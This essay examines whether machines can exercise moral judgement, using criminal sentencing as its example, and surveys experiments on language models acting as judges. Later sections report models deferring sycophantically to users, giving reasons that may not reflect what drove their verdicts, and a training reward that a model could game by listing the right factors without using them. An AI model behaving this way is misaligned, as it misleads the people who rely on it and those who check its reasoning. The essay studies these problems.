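Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no machine could exercise moral judgement. They are writing about autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human controller, but the argument would cover any machine that makes moral decisions:

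1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

They cite McDowell and Dancy to show that moral judgement isn't codifiable. They add that many philosophers who believe in moral principles, including Kantians, think people need judgement to apply them. They leave open what judgement consists of. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or an ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together. They think no programmed computer could have any of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit, intuitive know-how.

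They say much less about why a machine would need a moral code, according to the legal scholar John Danaher's commentary *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). Computers run on step-by-step instructions, but Danaher points out that these needn't include any moral principles, because a programmer can tell a machine how to work out its own from a large set of examples.

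Suppose a developer has records of *n* past cases. For case *i*, *xᵢ* is the file and *yᵢ* is the sentence in months. A neural network is a formula *f*(*x*; *w*) that turns a file *x* into a number of months, using a long list *w* of adjustable numbers, perhaps billions of them. The computer looks for the list that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*; *w*) − *yᵢ*)²

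The training procedure starts with random numbers, calculates a sentence for each file, measures the error, adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The developer wrote every one of these steps without mentioning youth, remorse or burglary. Nobody could identify any one of the finished numbers as a moral principle, either.

The argument therefore seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. If it means that people could state the principles, a machine that learns from cases may not need moral judgement to be codifiable. If it means that some program could produce the right verdict in every case, a machine does need moral judgement to be codifiable. McDowell and Dancy deny that a finite list of principles captures morality, but they haven't shown that such a program is impossible.

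The function from cases to just sentences could be computable even if no principle lay behind it. Suppose the just sentence depends only on what is in the case file, and that a file contains at most 10,000 characters (about four pages) drawn from a set of 100. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of the full length, and fewer of each shorter length. The total is enormous but finite, so a table pairing every possible file with its just sentence would also be finite, and a program could look up the answer. This proof shows only that uncodifiability doesn't make a sentencing machine logically impossible. Whether training can find a program of manageable size that gives good answers is a separate and mostly empirical question.

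A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is also finite and mechanical, so McDowell's prediction about codes may apply to it too. It probably does, in the sense that any network will make some mistakes. But the exceptions lawyers keep finding are to written rules, and a network can respond to combinations of facts that nobody anticipated. We can also measure how often it makes mistakes. Judges make mistakes too, so a proof that every program does would not show that judges do better.

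Dancy himself may have been open to this. According to Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might solve the problem of moral learning. He apparently didn't think the lack of a complete set of principles would stop a machine from learning to tell right from wrong.

Purves and colleagues accept that they could be wrong about morality or about machines, but say that if they are right, their argument applies to all future AI. Danaher agrees that the argument is about what is possible in principle, but finds both of its claims too uncertain to settle the matter. He also warns that claims about what AI can't do in principle "have a tendency to be disproven".

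### Fitting past verdicts and seeing the reasons

A better objection to learning machines is that a system can match past verdicts without learning the reasons for them. Graff imagines a healthcare robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. The robot learns from examples to step in whenever he tries to buy ordinary bread. Then a shop starts selling gluten-free bread. A human carer would see no reason to stop him from buying it, but the robot might have learned only to react to things shaped like bread, and so would stop him from buying safe food.

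The same thing could happen in sentencing. Suppose judges have always reduced sentences for young defendants whom somebody pressured into a crime. In the records, every defendant who was under pressure had older co-defendants, and nobody else did. A system that responds to pressure and a system that responds to older co-defendants would then propose the same sentence in every recorded case. However accurate they were on those records, the figures could not tell us which system we had. Only new kinds of case could:

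| | Somebody pressured him | Nobody pressured him |
|---|---|---|
| **He has older co-defendants** | Familiar case: both systems reduce the sentence | New case: only the system that responds to older co-defendants reduces it |
| **He has no older co-defendants** | New case: only the system that responds to pressure reduces the sentence | Familiar case: neither system reduces it |

An example for the top right is a 19-year-old who plans a burglary and talks two vulnerable older men into helping him. An example for the bottom left is a 19-year-old who burgles a house alone because strangers online have threatened to publish intimate photographs of him. Judges who understood why pressure reduces blame would see at once that only the second has that excuse, even if they had never met such a case.

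Developers could add cases like these to the training data, but the system might then find another shortcut. Graff uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to "add 2" to make the general point that any finite set of examples is compatible with endless ways of continuing. He also cites an experiment in which researchers altered pictures so slightly that people saw no meaningful difference. An image classifier that had been very accurate, and had correctly recognised a panda, called it a gibbon after the change.

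Testers should therefore use many cases that differ from the training examples in different ways, and keep them secret from the developers. This is hard with a language model, because it was trained on so much text that nobody can be sure a case is new to it. Testers also need to agree on the right answer. They may well agree that being blackmailed into a crime reduces blame, but they are less likely to agree on how many months it should take off the sentence.

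A system that passed a wide range of such tests would be responding to the reason itself rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Some philosophers would say that it still didn't understand *why* the reason mattered. But we also judge people's understanding largely by how they handle new cases and explain themselves. If lacking this further understanding never changed the length of anyone's sentence, the lack would have to matter for some other reason.

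### Empathy and a shared upbringing

Graff thinks that machines lack "moral sensitivity", the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. He takes the idea from McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle. Like practical wisdom, the skill resembles perception and cannot be codified, and Nussbaum compares it to playing jazz.

Systems that follow written rules lack this skill because a rule can only mention the kinds of features its author thought of. Whether a care robot should tell an elderly patient's family that he has refused his medicine depends partly on what the family is like. The programmer could add "if the family is appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people can show through tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

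For systems that learn, Graff points to empathy and a shared upbringing. Graff considers empathy necessary because it lets us see what would count as harming someone in a new situation. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also report that people who study moral decision-making by machines often worry about a lack of empathy. Upbringing matters because children learn the point of a moral lesson, not just the verdict. An adult who tells a child off for teasing will ask how she would feel if someone did it to her, and she can also hear how serious it is from the adult's tone. In Graff's account, a neural network gets only a label, such as "wrong", or a number.

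Graff accepts that a learning machine could in principle act as well as a good person, but he worries that we couldn't reliably tell in advance whether it would. We trust people partly because of the reasons they give and how they give them, and those signs are meaningful only among people whose lives have enough in common. Graff's conclusion is much weaker than Purves and colleagues', since it concerns our grounds for trusting a machine rather than what a machine could do.

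Some of Graff's reasons apply less to courts than to ordinary life. He thinks morality resists rules largely because personal relationships are unique, so that what a person owes an old friend depends on their shared history. But a judge who was an old friend of the defendant would have to step aside. Graff also argues that no training example could include everything a person sees, hears and remembers when making a moral decision. A sentencing court works largely from documents, and the judge is supposed to ignore any personal memories of the defendant's family.

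Language models also complicate Graff's account of correction. If a person does wrong, he says, we can explain why it was wrong and see whether she understands, whereas we can't ask a neural network to imagine someone else's point of view. People now ask chatbots to do this all the time. Their training text also includes a vast number of explanations of why things are wrong, as well as verdicts. But fluent answers may be poor evidence of understanding, because developers train the models to give responses that people like. We learn little from a chatbot's "I see your point" until we see how it handles the next few cases.

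Graff ends by suggesting that moral machines might still be useful, and that they best suit public decisions in which officials shouldn't use personal discretion. One example is rationing treatment after a disaster, for which most countries already have checklists or decision trees. He contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Most of them had made innocent administrative mistakes. Some politicians and journalists partly blamed the officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider each family's case.

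Sentencing is a public decision too, but courts have discretion for good reasons. By Graff's standards, a rule-based program could safely calculate the reduction for an early guilty plea, but it could not safely judge how much the influence of the 19-year-old's friends lessens his blame.

### The nice teenager

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant machines more than Graff does, at least for the sake of argument. They suppose that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions could reliably act as a person with good habits would, even without feelings. They call this "nice teenager level" morality, after a remark by the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who asked what a virtuous adult has that a nice adolescent lacks. Nice adolescents want to do the right thing, but they can't yet tell what it is in difficult situations.

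Groff and Symons argue that such a machine would lack practical wisdom, which they understand as a rational power to see what a particular situation requires. This power is necessary because values conflict. For example, someone who could spare a friend's feelings by lying has to decide whether honesty or kindness matters more this time, and consider how the lie would affect trust between them later. A machine can draw only on rules or on patterns in its training examples, and Groff and Symons say that the only rule that always works is to do what a wise person would do. They doubt that machine learning could assign non-arbitrary weights to competing principles.

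If they are right, machines shouldn't pass sentence in hard cases. We wouldn't let a well-meaning 19-year-old sentence the burglar, however good his habits were. But it isn't clear why a machine's weights would have to be arbitrary. They would depend on the decisions it had learned from, much as a judge's weights depend on her upbringing and years in court. If "non-arbitrary" means "correct", a machine's weights might be correct too, and we would again have to test it on new cases.

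Groff and Symons think that exercising practical wisdom isn't a matter of following any regular pattern, however complicated, so a system that works by finding patterns could never reproduce it. They acknowledge that believing in such a power requires a metaphysics in which not everything comes down to regular sequences of events. Many people would reject that metaphysics because they think a judge's brain follows physical regularities like everything else. They would have to conclude either that judges don't have this power or that a regular process can produce it after all, in which case a computer might have it too.

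### Reckoning without caring

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thinks machines lack concern for the world. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the calculating and pattern-finding that computers already do extremely well. Judgement, as he uses the word, is dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation.

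Smith thinks concern is necessary because every system works with a description of the world, and descriptions can be wrong. People who care about the truth check their description against the world and abandon it when it doesn't fit. Suppose the 19-year-old's file lists a conviction from a city he has never visited. A reckoning system would add the points for a previous conviction, but a judge who cared about whom she was sending to prison might ask whether the clerk had attached somebody else's record.

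He thinks neither today's techniques nor the successors researchers have proposed will produce a machine that judges, though he doesn't claim that no machine ever could. He worries that people will use systems that merely reckon for work that needs judgement.

His account explains well why a judge ought to care, but a judge who cares deeply may still miss the wrong record at the end of a long day, while a program that cares about nothing may catch it because it has been programmed to compare addresses. A court could plant many kinds of errors in test files and compare how many the judge and the program find. If the program found more, the judge's concern might still matter to the defendant, as part of bearing the moral weight of the decision, but it would no longer be a reason to expect better decisions from the judge.

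### Attempts to build a wise machine

Researchers have built several systems that learn something about morality, but all fall well short of practical wisdom. Graff describes two programs, W.D. and its successor GenEth, that infer rules from examples. People first have to specify which duties are at stake in each example and how strongly, so people make most of the moral judgments, as the judge would with Thomsen's sentencing program. In 2006, Marcello Guarini built a neural network that learned from 60 college students' moral intuitions about a set of cases and then judged new cases with some accuracy. It learned a moral pattern without anyone stating a rule, but agreeing with college students is a modest standard.

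Groff and Symons discuss Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that the AI company DeepMind trained to follow rules such as not pretending to have a body. It followed them fairly reliably but had no way to decide between them when they conflicted. More recently, the AI company Anthropic has tried to rely less on rules. In January 2026 it published a "constitution" for its Claude models, in which it says that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that it wants the models to have the practical wisdom to apply those values. The constitution sets out what Anthropic hopes to produce, but we need experiments on how language models actually decide to show whether it has succeeded.

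Other work proposes ways to give machines practical wisdom. Groff and Symons discuss "artificial phronesis", the philosopher John Sullins's term for methods of programming practical wisdom into a machine. An abstract by the philosopher Mario De Caro in the University of Gdańsk's *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025) describes research on whether AI could learn virtuous behaviour through role-playing games and moral simulations. This is a sensible idea if wisdom comes from experience, as Aristotle thought, because a machine could work through more cases in a day than a judge hears in a career. But somebody would have to score the games, which is harder than scoring chess, where the rules determine who won, because no rule determines whether an eight-month sentence was just. The machine could become wise this way only if the scoring already reflected good judgement.

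Graff's worry about correction has prompted a different kind of proposal. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should build them to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. If an appeal court criticised a sentencing system built this way, the system would change its approach in that case and in others that raised the same issue. That would be useful even if the system felt no remorse.

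Writers also disagree about the purpose of this work. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgements, and that we have barely started on the problems this raises. Russo (2026), in *Implementing Wisdom. Machines, Phronesis, and the Good Life*, makes the more modest claim that deep learning can help people understand and use practical judgement, provided they have also been cultivating their own wisdom. On his view, a machine's analysis of past sentences might teach a good judge something about her own decisions, but it probably wouldn't make a bad judge wise.

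### Right decisions without the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, meant to hold even if machines decide as well as people do. They argue that when someone does a grave thing, their reasons matter morally as well as their actions. Suppose a soldier joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. Most of us would still think there was something seriously wrong with sending him. An autonomous weapon wouldn't hate anyone, but it wouldn't act for good reasons either. On one leading account, acting for a reason requires a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. On another, it requires that some consideration strike you as important. Purves and colleagues think a machine can meet neither requirement.

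They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, who behaves properly but can't appreciate moral reasons. Some sociopaths are bound to get into any army, but it would be much worse for a government to recruit them deliberately. Similarly, some judges are probably indifferent to the people they sentence, and we put up with this because we can't always tell which ones. Replacing judges with machines would mean deliberately choosing an indifferent judge for every case.

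Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers are not ideal. He would rather deploy a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Real judges aren't ideal either. The judge in Frankel's story added a year to a sentence because the defendant had insulted him, and a machine could not have taken offence. But a machine can produce the effects of a bad reason without having one. A network that has learned racial bias from past sentences can, without any ill will, cause people to serve extra months because of their race.

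Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, reads Purves and colleagues as arguing that deploying autonomous weapons would be impermissible, and considers the argument unsound. Purves and colleagues, however, say they aren't defending an absolute prohibition. They think there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but that it could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than people.

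Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who nevertheless picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. If a judge and a sentencing machine had these error rates, choosing the judge would mean 15 more unjust sentences in every 100. It is hard to believe that the judge's better motives would justify this to the 15 people serving those sentences.

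But nobody can check which sentences were just, so a court will rarely know that a machine is better than a judge by anything like this margin. As long as the court can't tell which decides better, the reason Purves and colleagues identify favours the judge. How much it favours her depends on whether she actually acts for the right reasons, which the court can't simply assume.

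## How language models decide when asked to judge

Because researchers can't look up the just sentence for a case, they have mostly tested language models as judges in two ways. Some give a model a case that human judges have already decided and compare the answers. Others change one detail of a case and check whether the model's answer changes.

### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on people. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Kloehn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case was a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), but the researchers wrote the lawyers' briefs and built them around one easily understood question of law.

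In some versions of the case, precedent supported the lower court's decision, and in others it didn't. The defendant also came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, because of characteristics legally irrelevant to the appeal. Each judge saw only one of the four combinations.

The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The sample was small, with 32 judges by Spamann and Kloehn's count and 31 by a later one. With about eight judges per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the precedent.

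Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not, as had been the case with law students. Posner and Saran then reworded their instructions to try to make the model behave more like the human judges, but this did not work. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies the legal rule regardless of sympathy or whether the result is fair.

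This doesn't show that GPT-4o would ignore the 19-year-old burglar's youth. The defendant's characteristics were irrelevant to the war-crimes appeal, but English sentencing guidelines list immaturity as a mitigating factor, so even a strict formalist would have to consider it. A formalist is more likely to misjudge a factor that no guideline mentions, such as the burglar's belief that the house was due for demolition.

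### A car accident and two kinds of law

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. The researchers varied which answer the law supported, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might tell the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard might tell it to apply the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

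They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that rules constrained the judges more than standards did. They found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. They reported that 100 per cent of GPT-5's answers were legally correct, compared with 52 per cent of the judges'. If there were only two possible answers, tossing a coin would have done about as well as the judges, although with 61 judges the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. "Correct" means following the law as the experimenters read it. Where the law was a standard, some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

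| Who decided | Did the law affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges, war-crimes appeal | No detectable effect | Yes |
| Law students, war-crimes appeal | Yes | Little or not at all |
| GPT-4o, war-crimes appeal | Yes, strongly | No |
| Federal judges, car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| GPT-5, car accident | Yes, always | No |

### Whether the judges' departures were wise

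Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength. Judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social consequences, but GPT-4o seems unable to. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture when he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

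Most of us wouldn't, but that doesn't settle whether students are worse at this task. Professionals are surely better at running a trial, but they have also had longer to pick up bad habits, and a student who has just taken a course on precedent might apply it more carefully. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes the argument in her column and found it funny. The argument assumes that whatever experienced judges do differently is better, which the experiment was supposed to help us find out.

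A critic could reply that Posner and Saran are describing errors as wisdom. If the judges' departures were wise, they should depend on something that matters morally. In the war-crimes appeal they depended on how sympathetic the defendant was, which is a poor reason to read a precedent differently. In the accident case they had no detectable link to sympathy for either side, so mercy doesn't explain them. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, which sounds more like noise than equity.

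The critic seems to be right, at least on the published results. But neither experiment was a good test of wisdom, because neither compared a case where the law worked well with one where it plainly failed.

A better test could use two versions of the invented statute on burglary in groups. In one, the legislature never thought about teenagers led astray by older friends. In the other, it considered exempting them and refused. A wise judge might depart from the statute's words only in the first version. A formalist would depart from them in neither, and a judge ruled by sympathy would do so in both.

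*JusticeAxis* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses criminal cases to measure whether a model's judgments lean towards applying rules rigidly or towards using discretion with no legal basis, and scores those judgments against three reference answers written by lawyers. Models of different sizes failed in different ways, so it is probably too simple to call AI formalist. Adding a system that organises the elements of a case and draws on checked experience corrected some of the failures.

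Another of Posner's explanations for the formalism is that models learn from the "official story" of law. Published judgments give formal reasons for a decision and tend to leave out whatever else influenced the judge. A model trained on these judgments would learn how judges justify their decisions rather than how they reach them. That might make the model a poor imitation of a judge, but it could also make it a better judge if the official story describes what judges are supposed to do.

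### Close to the average judge

An appeal has a legally correct answer, or at least a defensible one, but a judge passing sentence has to choose a number of months or years. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in *Justice Quarterly*, asked 123 retired judges to pass sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the same cases to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, using plain instructions, instructions with worked examples, and instructions to reason step by step.

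The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, and treat the average as a minimal standard. They argue that models that do better than the judges by this standard are also closer to any plausible correct answer, and that a properly prompted model can therefore sentence more accurately than a judge.

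There is something to this. Let *μ* be the judges' average sentence, *σ* the standard deviation of their sentences (a measure of how widely they spread), and *t* the just sentence. The judges' average squared error is then

*σ*² + (*μ* − *t*)²

A model that always gives *m* months has a squared error of (*m* − *t*)². If *m* equals the judges' average, *μ*, the model has a smaller squared error than the typical judge whatever *t* is, because its error doesn't include the *σ*² that comes from the judges' disagreement.

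The argument can fail if the model is only near the average. Suppose the judges average 60 months with a standard deviation of 20, and the model always gives 72. It is 12 months from the average, while the judges are typically 20 months from it, so it passes the study's test. Whether it is closer to justice depends on where justice lies:

| Just sentence | Judges' typical error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
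| 72 months | 23 months | 0 months |
| 60 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 40 months | 28 months | 32 months |

In this example, the judges do better whenever the just sentence is below about 49 months. Many philosophers of punishment think courts punish too harshly, so a just sentence well below the average is quite plausible.

An average sentence can also be one that no thoughtful person would give. If half the judges gave 40 months and half gave 80, the average would be 60. If 40 months were the just sentence, half the judges would have given it, but a model that always gave 60 never would.

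The smaller variation is more clearly an advantage, since it matters to an offender whether his sentence depends on which judge he gets. But the 123 judges are different people with different views, while repeated answers from one model are more like one judge hearing the same case again and again. Similar offenders would get similar sentences if every court used that model, but some of the variation would return if courts chose different models or worded their instructions differently. Two cases are also too few to show whether a model can distinguish more serious robberies from less serious ones.

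### What would count as a better sentence

Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, asks when an algorithm would perform well enough to replace a judge. He rejects matching judges' sentences as the standard because judges make mistakes. If bias leads a judge to give an offender eight months instead of six, an algorithm that gives six has improved on the judge's sentence. Similarly, we wouldn't want software that reads medical scans merely to match radiologists if it could do better.

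Ryberg proposes instead that an algorithm does better if its sentences are preferable according to our best ethical theory of punishment. He thinks this standard is plainly right but almost useless for now, because philosophers don't agree on the best theory. Most theories also explain why we may punish people at all but give little guidance on how much. Even a retributivist who believes that worse crimes deserve worse punishments may have no way to tell whether a particular burglar deserves six months or eight.

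He makes a related argument about risk scores. The two kinds of error can do different amounts of harm, so a less accurate score could be preferable if it makes fewer of the more harmful errors.

Ryberg says that keeping a human judge in charge doesn't avoid the difficulty. If judges give different sentences after seeing an algorithm's recommendations, we still need to know whether the new sentences are better.

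Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, find a similar gap in proposals to use language models to interpret the law. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that chatbots might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. His example was an insurance dispute over whether installing a ground-level trampoline was "landscaping". Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could report very accurately what ordinary people think, the judge would still have to make a moral and political choice, because applying a legal term to a case always involves values. Even if 80 per cent of people would call an ambulance a vehicle, a park that bans vehicles might still have to let one in. A judge given a model that perfectly reproduced the judges' average sentence would still face the same kind of choice.

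Ryberg accepts that we can reject an algorithm whose results are absurd, such as one that gives every thief a life sentence. We can probably go further without a complete theory of punishment. Whatever the right sentence for burglary is, it shouldn't depend on the defendant's sex or on which lawyer spoke first, and researchers can test whether an algorithm's sentences depend on either.

### Facts that should make no difference

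Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a large test of this kind on 16 models. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They then changed one characteristic at a time and asked the models to sentence the defendant in each version. They left out cases where the characteristic was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

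The researchers first set the models' "temperature", which controls how random their answers are, to zero. Even so, altering one of these characteristics changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of judgments on average.

A changed sentence isn't necessarily a biased one, since the changes could go in both directions and cancel out. To look for bias, Hu and colleagues estimated

ln(*sentence* + 1) = *baseline for this judgment* + *a* × *changed characteristic* + *error*

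Because each case has its own baseline, the model's sentence in a case is compared only with its sentences in altered versions of the same case. If *a* is reliably above or below zero, the characteristic shifts sentences in one direction.

With 96 such comparisons for each model, some will look like bias by chance, about ten at the loosest threshold the researchers used. They therefore calculated how likely chance was to produce as many as they found. Of the 15 models they tested at zero temperature, 14 had too many for chance to be a good explanation.

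Many of the biases resembled those of human courts. When the defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient toward women. When household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas. Some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they can't have learned every bias from court records.

The level of the court was one of the strongest influences. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might have learned to associate them with long sentences, then added months because of the court's name even when the crime was the same. This is the same kind of shortcut as reducing a sentence because the defendant's friends are older, whether or not they pressured him.

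The models' sentences also differed from the courts' by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 per cent of the real sentence. A term that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent, so many of the models' terms must have been much too long by the courts' standards. Models that came closer to the real sentences tended to be more biased, which supports Ryberg's objection to using agreement with judges as the goal.

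This is hard to reconcile with the finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but the tasks were different. The war-crimes appeal had a precedent that favored one of two answers. A sentencing law that allows three to ten years gives a formalist much less guidance, so associations from the training data may influence the choice of sentence. That is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and legal systems.

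### When the better advocate wins

A judge should change her mind when a lawyer makes a good point, but a defendant shouldn't go to prison because the prosecutor writes better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how 20 model configurations respond to competing advocates. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering.

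The researchers used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed with each other. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. For each test, the researchers randomly drew one argument for each side, from two different advocates, and asked every judge model which side should win.

Because each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge model that paid no attention to the arguments would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as

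*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates in *n* trials against each other. If one wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The highest possible value is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

Advocates could sway every configuration to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the strongest won between 63 and 90 per cent of the time.

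Some of this sensitivity to argument may be desirable. A good judge can be moved by a reason, such as a lawyer's point that the 19-year-old's friends planned the burglary. In a further test, the same model argued both sides, but only one version had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so the judge models seem to have responded partly to legal substance.

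A model can also look independent because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was the least persuadable when it did minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its answer in 58 per cent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the steadiest, changing its answer in 11 per cent. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed theirs in between 14 and 18 per cent.

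Even 11 per cent is a lot when someone's liberty is at stake. Competent judges had split on these hard cases, so perhaps either answer was defensible, but choosing by the order of the arguments is no better than flipping a coin. In his lecture, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Suttle and Lillis didn't run the same test on human judges, so we don't know how often swapping the arguments would change their minds.

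Models may also defer to the user. Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. When given only the argument, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its original answer in 11 per cent of trials. When it was also given its earlier answer, as it would be in a conversation, it switched in 55 per cent. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning, switched less often when given its earlier answer, in 11 per cent of trials rather than 17. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's switches to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful.

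### Training a model to predict sentences

All these experiments used general models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained one specifically to predict the prison terms that Chinese courts give. Their system, MSR², starts from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and deals with a case in several steps:

1. It reads the facts and writes an initial analysis.
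2. It lists the factors that bear on the sentence. Some are objective, such as how much money was stolen. Others take judgement, such as the defendant's attitude when he confessed.
3. When it needs information, it writes a search query and chooses where to send it: statutes, legal books, precedents or sentencing guidelines. It gets back the three best matches and carries on reasoning.
4. It gives a sentence.

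The searches matter because much of sentencing law consists of detailed rules. In one case, a man named Deng cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. The national statute sets three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount, but the model would have to find a provincial rule under which 50,000 yuan counts as huge. Deng confessed, repaid the money and obtained his victim's forgiveness, and the court gave him three years.

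During training, the model attempts cases from a set of past judgments and receives a reward for each attempt:

*R* = (1 − *λ*)*O* + *λP*

*O* is 1 if the predicted and real sentences fall in the same one of ten bands, and 0 if they don't. *P* is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives the list of factors. *λ* sets how much that score counts. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that earned high rewards more likely.

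Chen and colleagues added *P* because a model can reach the right sentence through bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the result would reinforce that reasoning. How far *P* corrects this depends on *λ*. For example, one attempt might find the right band with a poor list of factors, scored at 0.2, while another finds the wrong band with a good list, scored at 0.9. If *λ* is 0.5, the first earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.45. The second earns more only if *λ* is above about 0.59.

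They report that MSR² predicts sentences more accurately than earlier methods, but the earlier methods were not very accurate. On the larger of their two datasets, none of the older programs that sort cases directly into bands was right more than about 42 per cent of the time. A simple program that counts words did nearly as well as any of them. Qwen3-8B without extra training was right 11 per cent of the time, and a version nearly 30 times its size was right 38 per cent of the time. The dataset was also easier than a real court's caseload, because it left out cases with several charges, life sentences, death sentences and sentences without prison.

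The last exclusion would matter a great deal to the 19-year-old, because the main question in his case is whether he goes to prison at all. In Ryberg's example, a system trained this way would be rewarded for giving the biased eight-month sentence.

### Right answers and right reasons

A model that passes sentence fairly should do so because of the facts that make the sentence fair, but its written reasons are weak evidence that it did. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what determined its decision, and Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner. The *P* in Chen and colleagues' reward credits a model for listing the right factors whether or not it uses them, so a model could write "led by older friends" to earn the reward while basing its prediction entirely on the charge.

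We can learn more by changing the facts and comparing the sentence with the reasons:

| | The sentence changes | The sentence stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Change a fact that the reasons rely on** | The fact probably mattered | The stated reason may be decoration |
| **Change a fact that the reasons leave out** | Something unstated influenced the sentence | No sign of a hidden influence |

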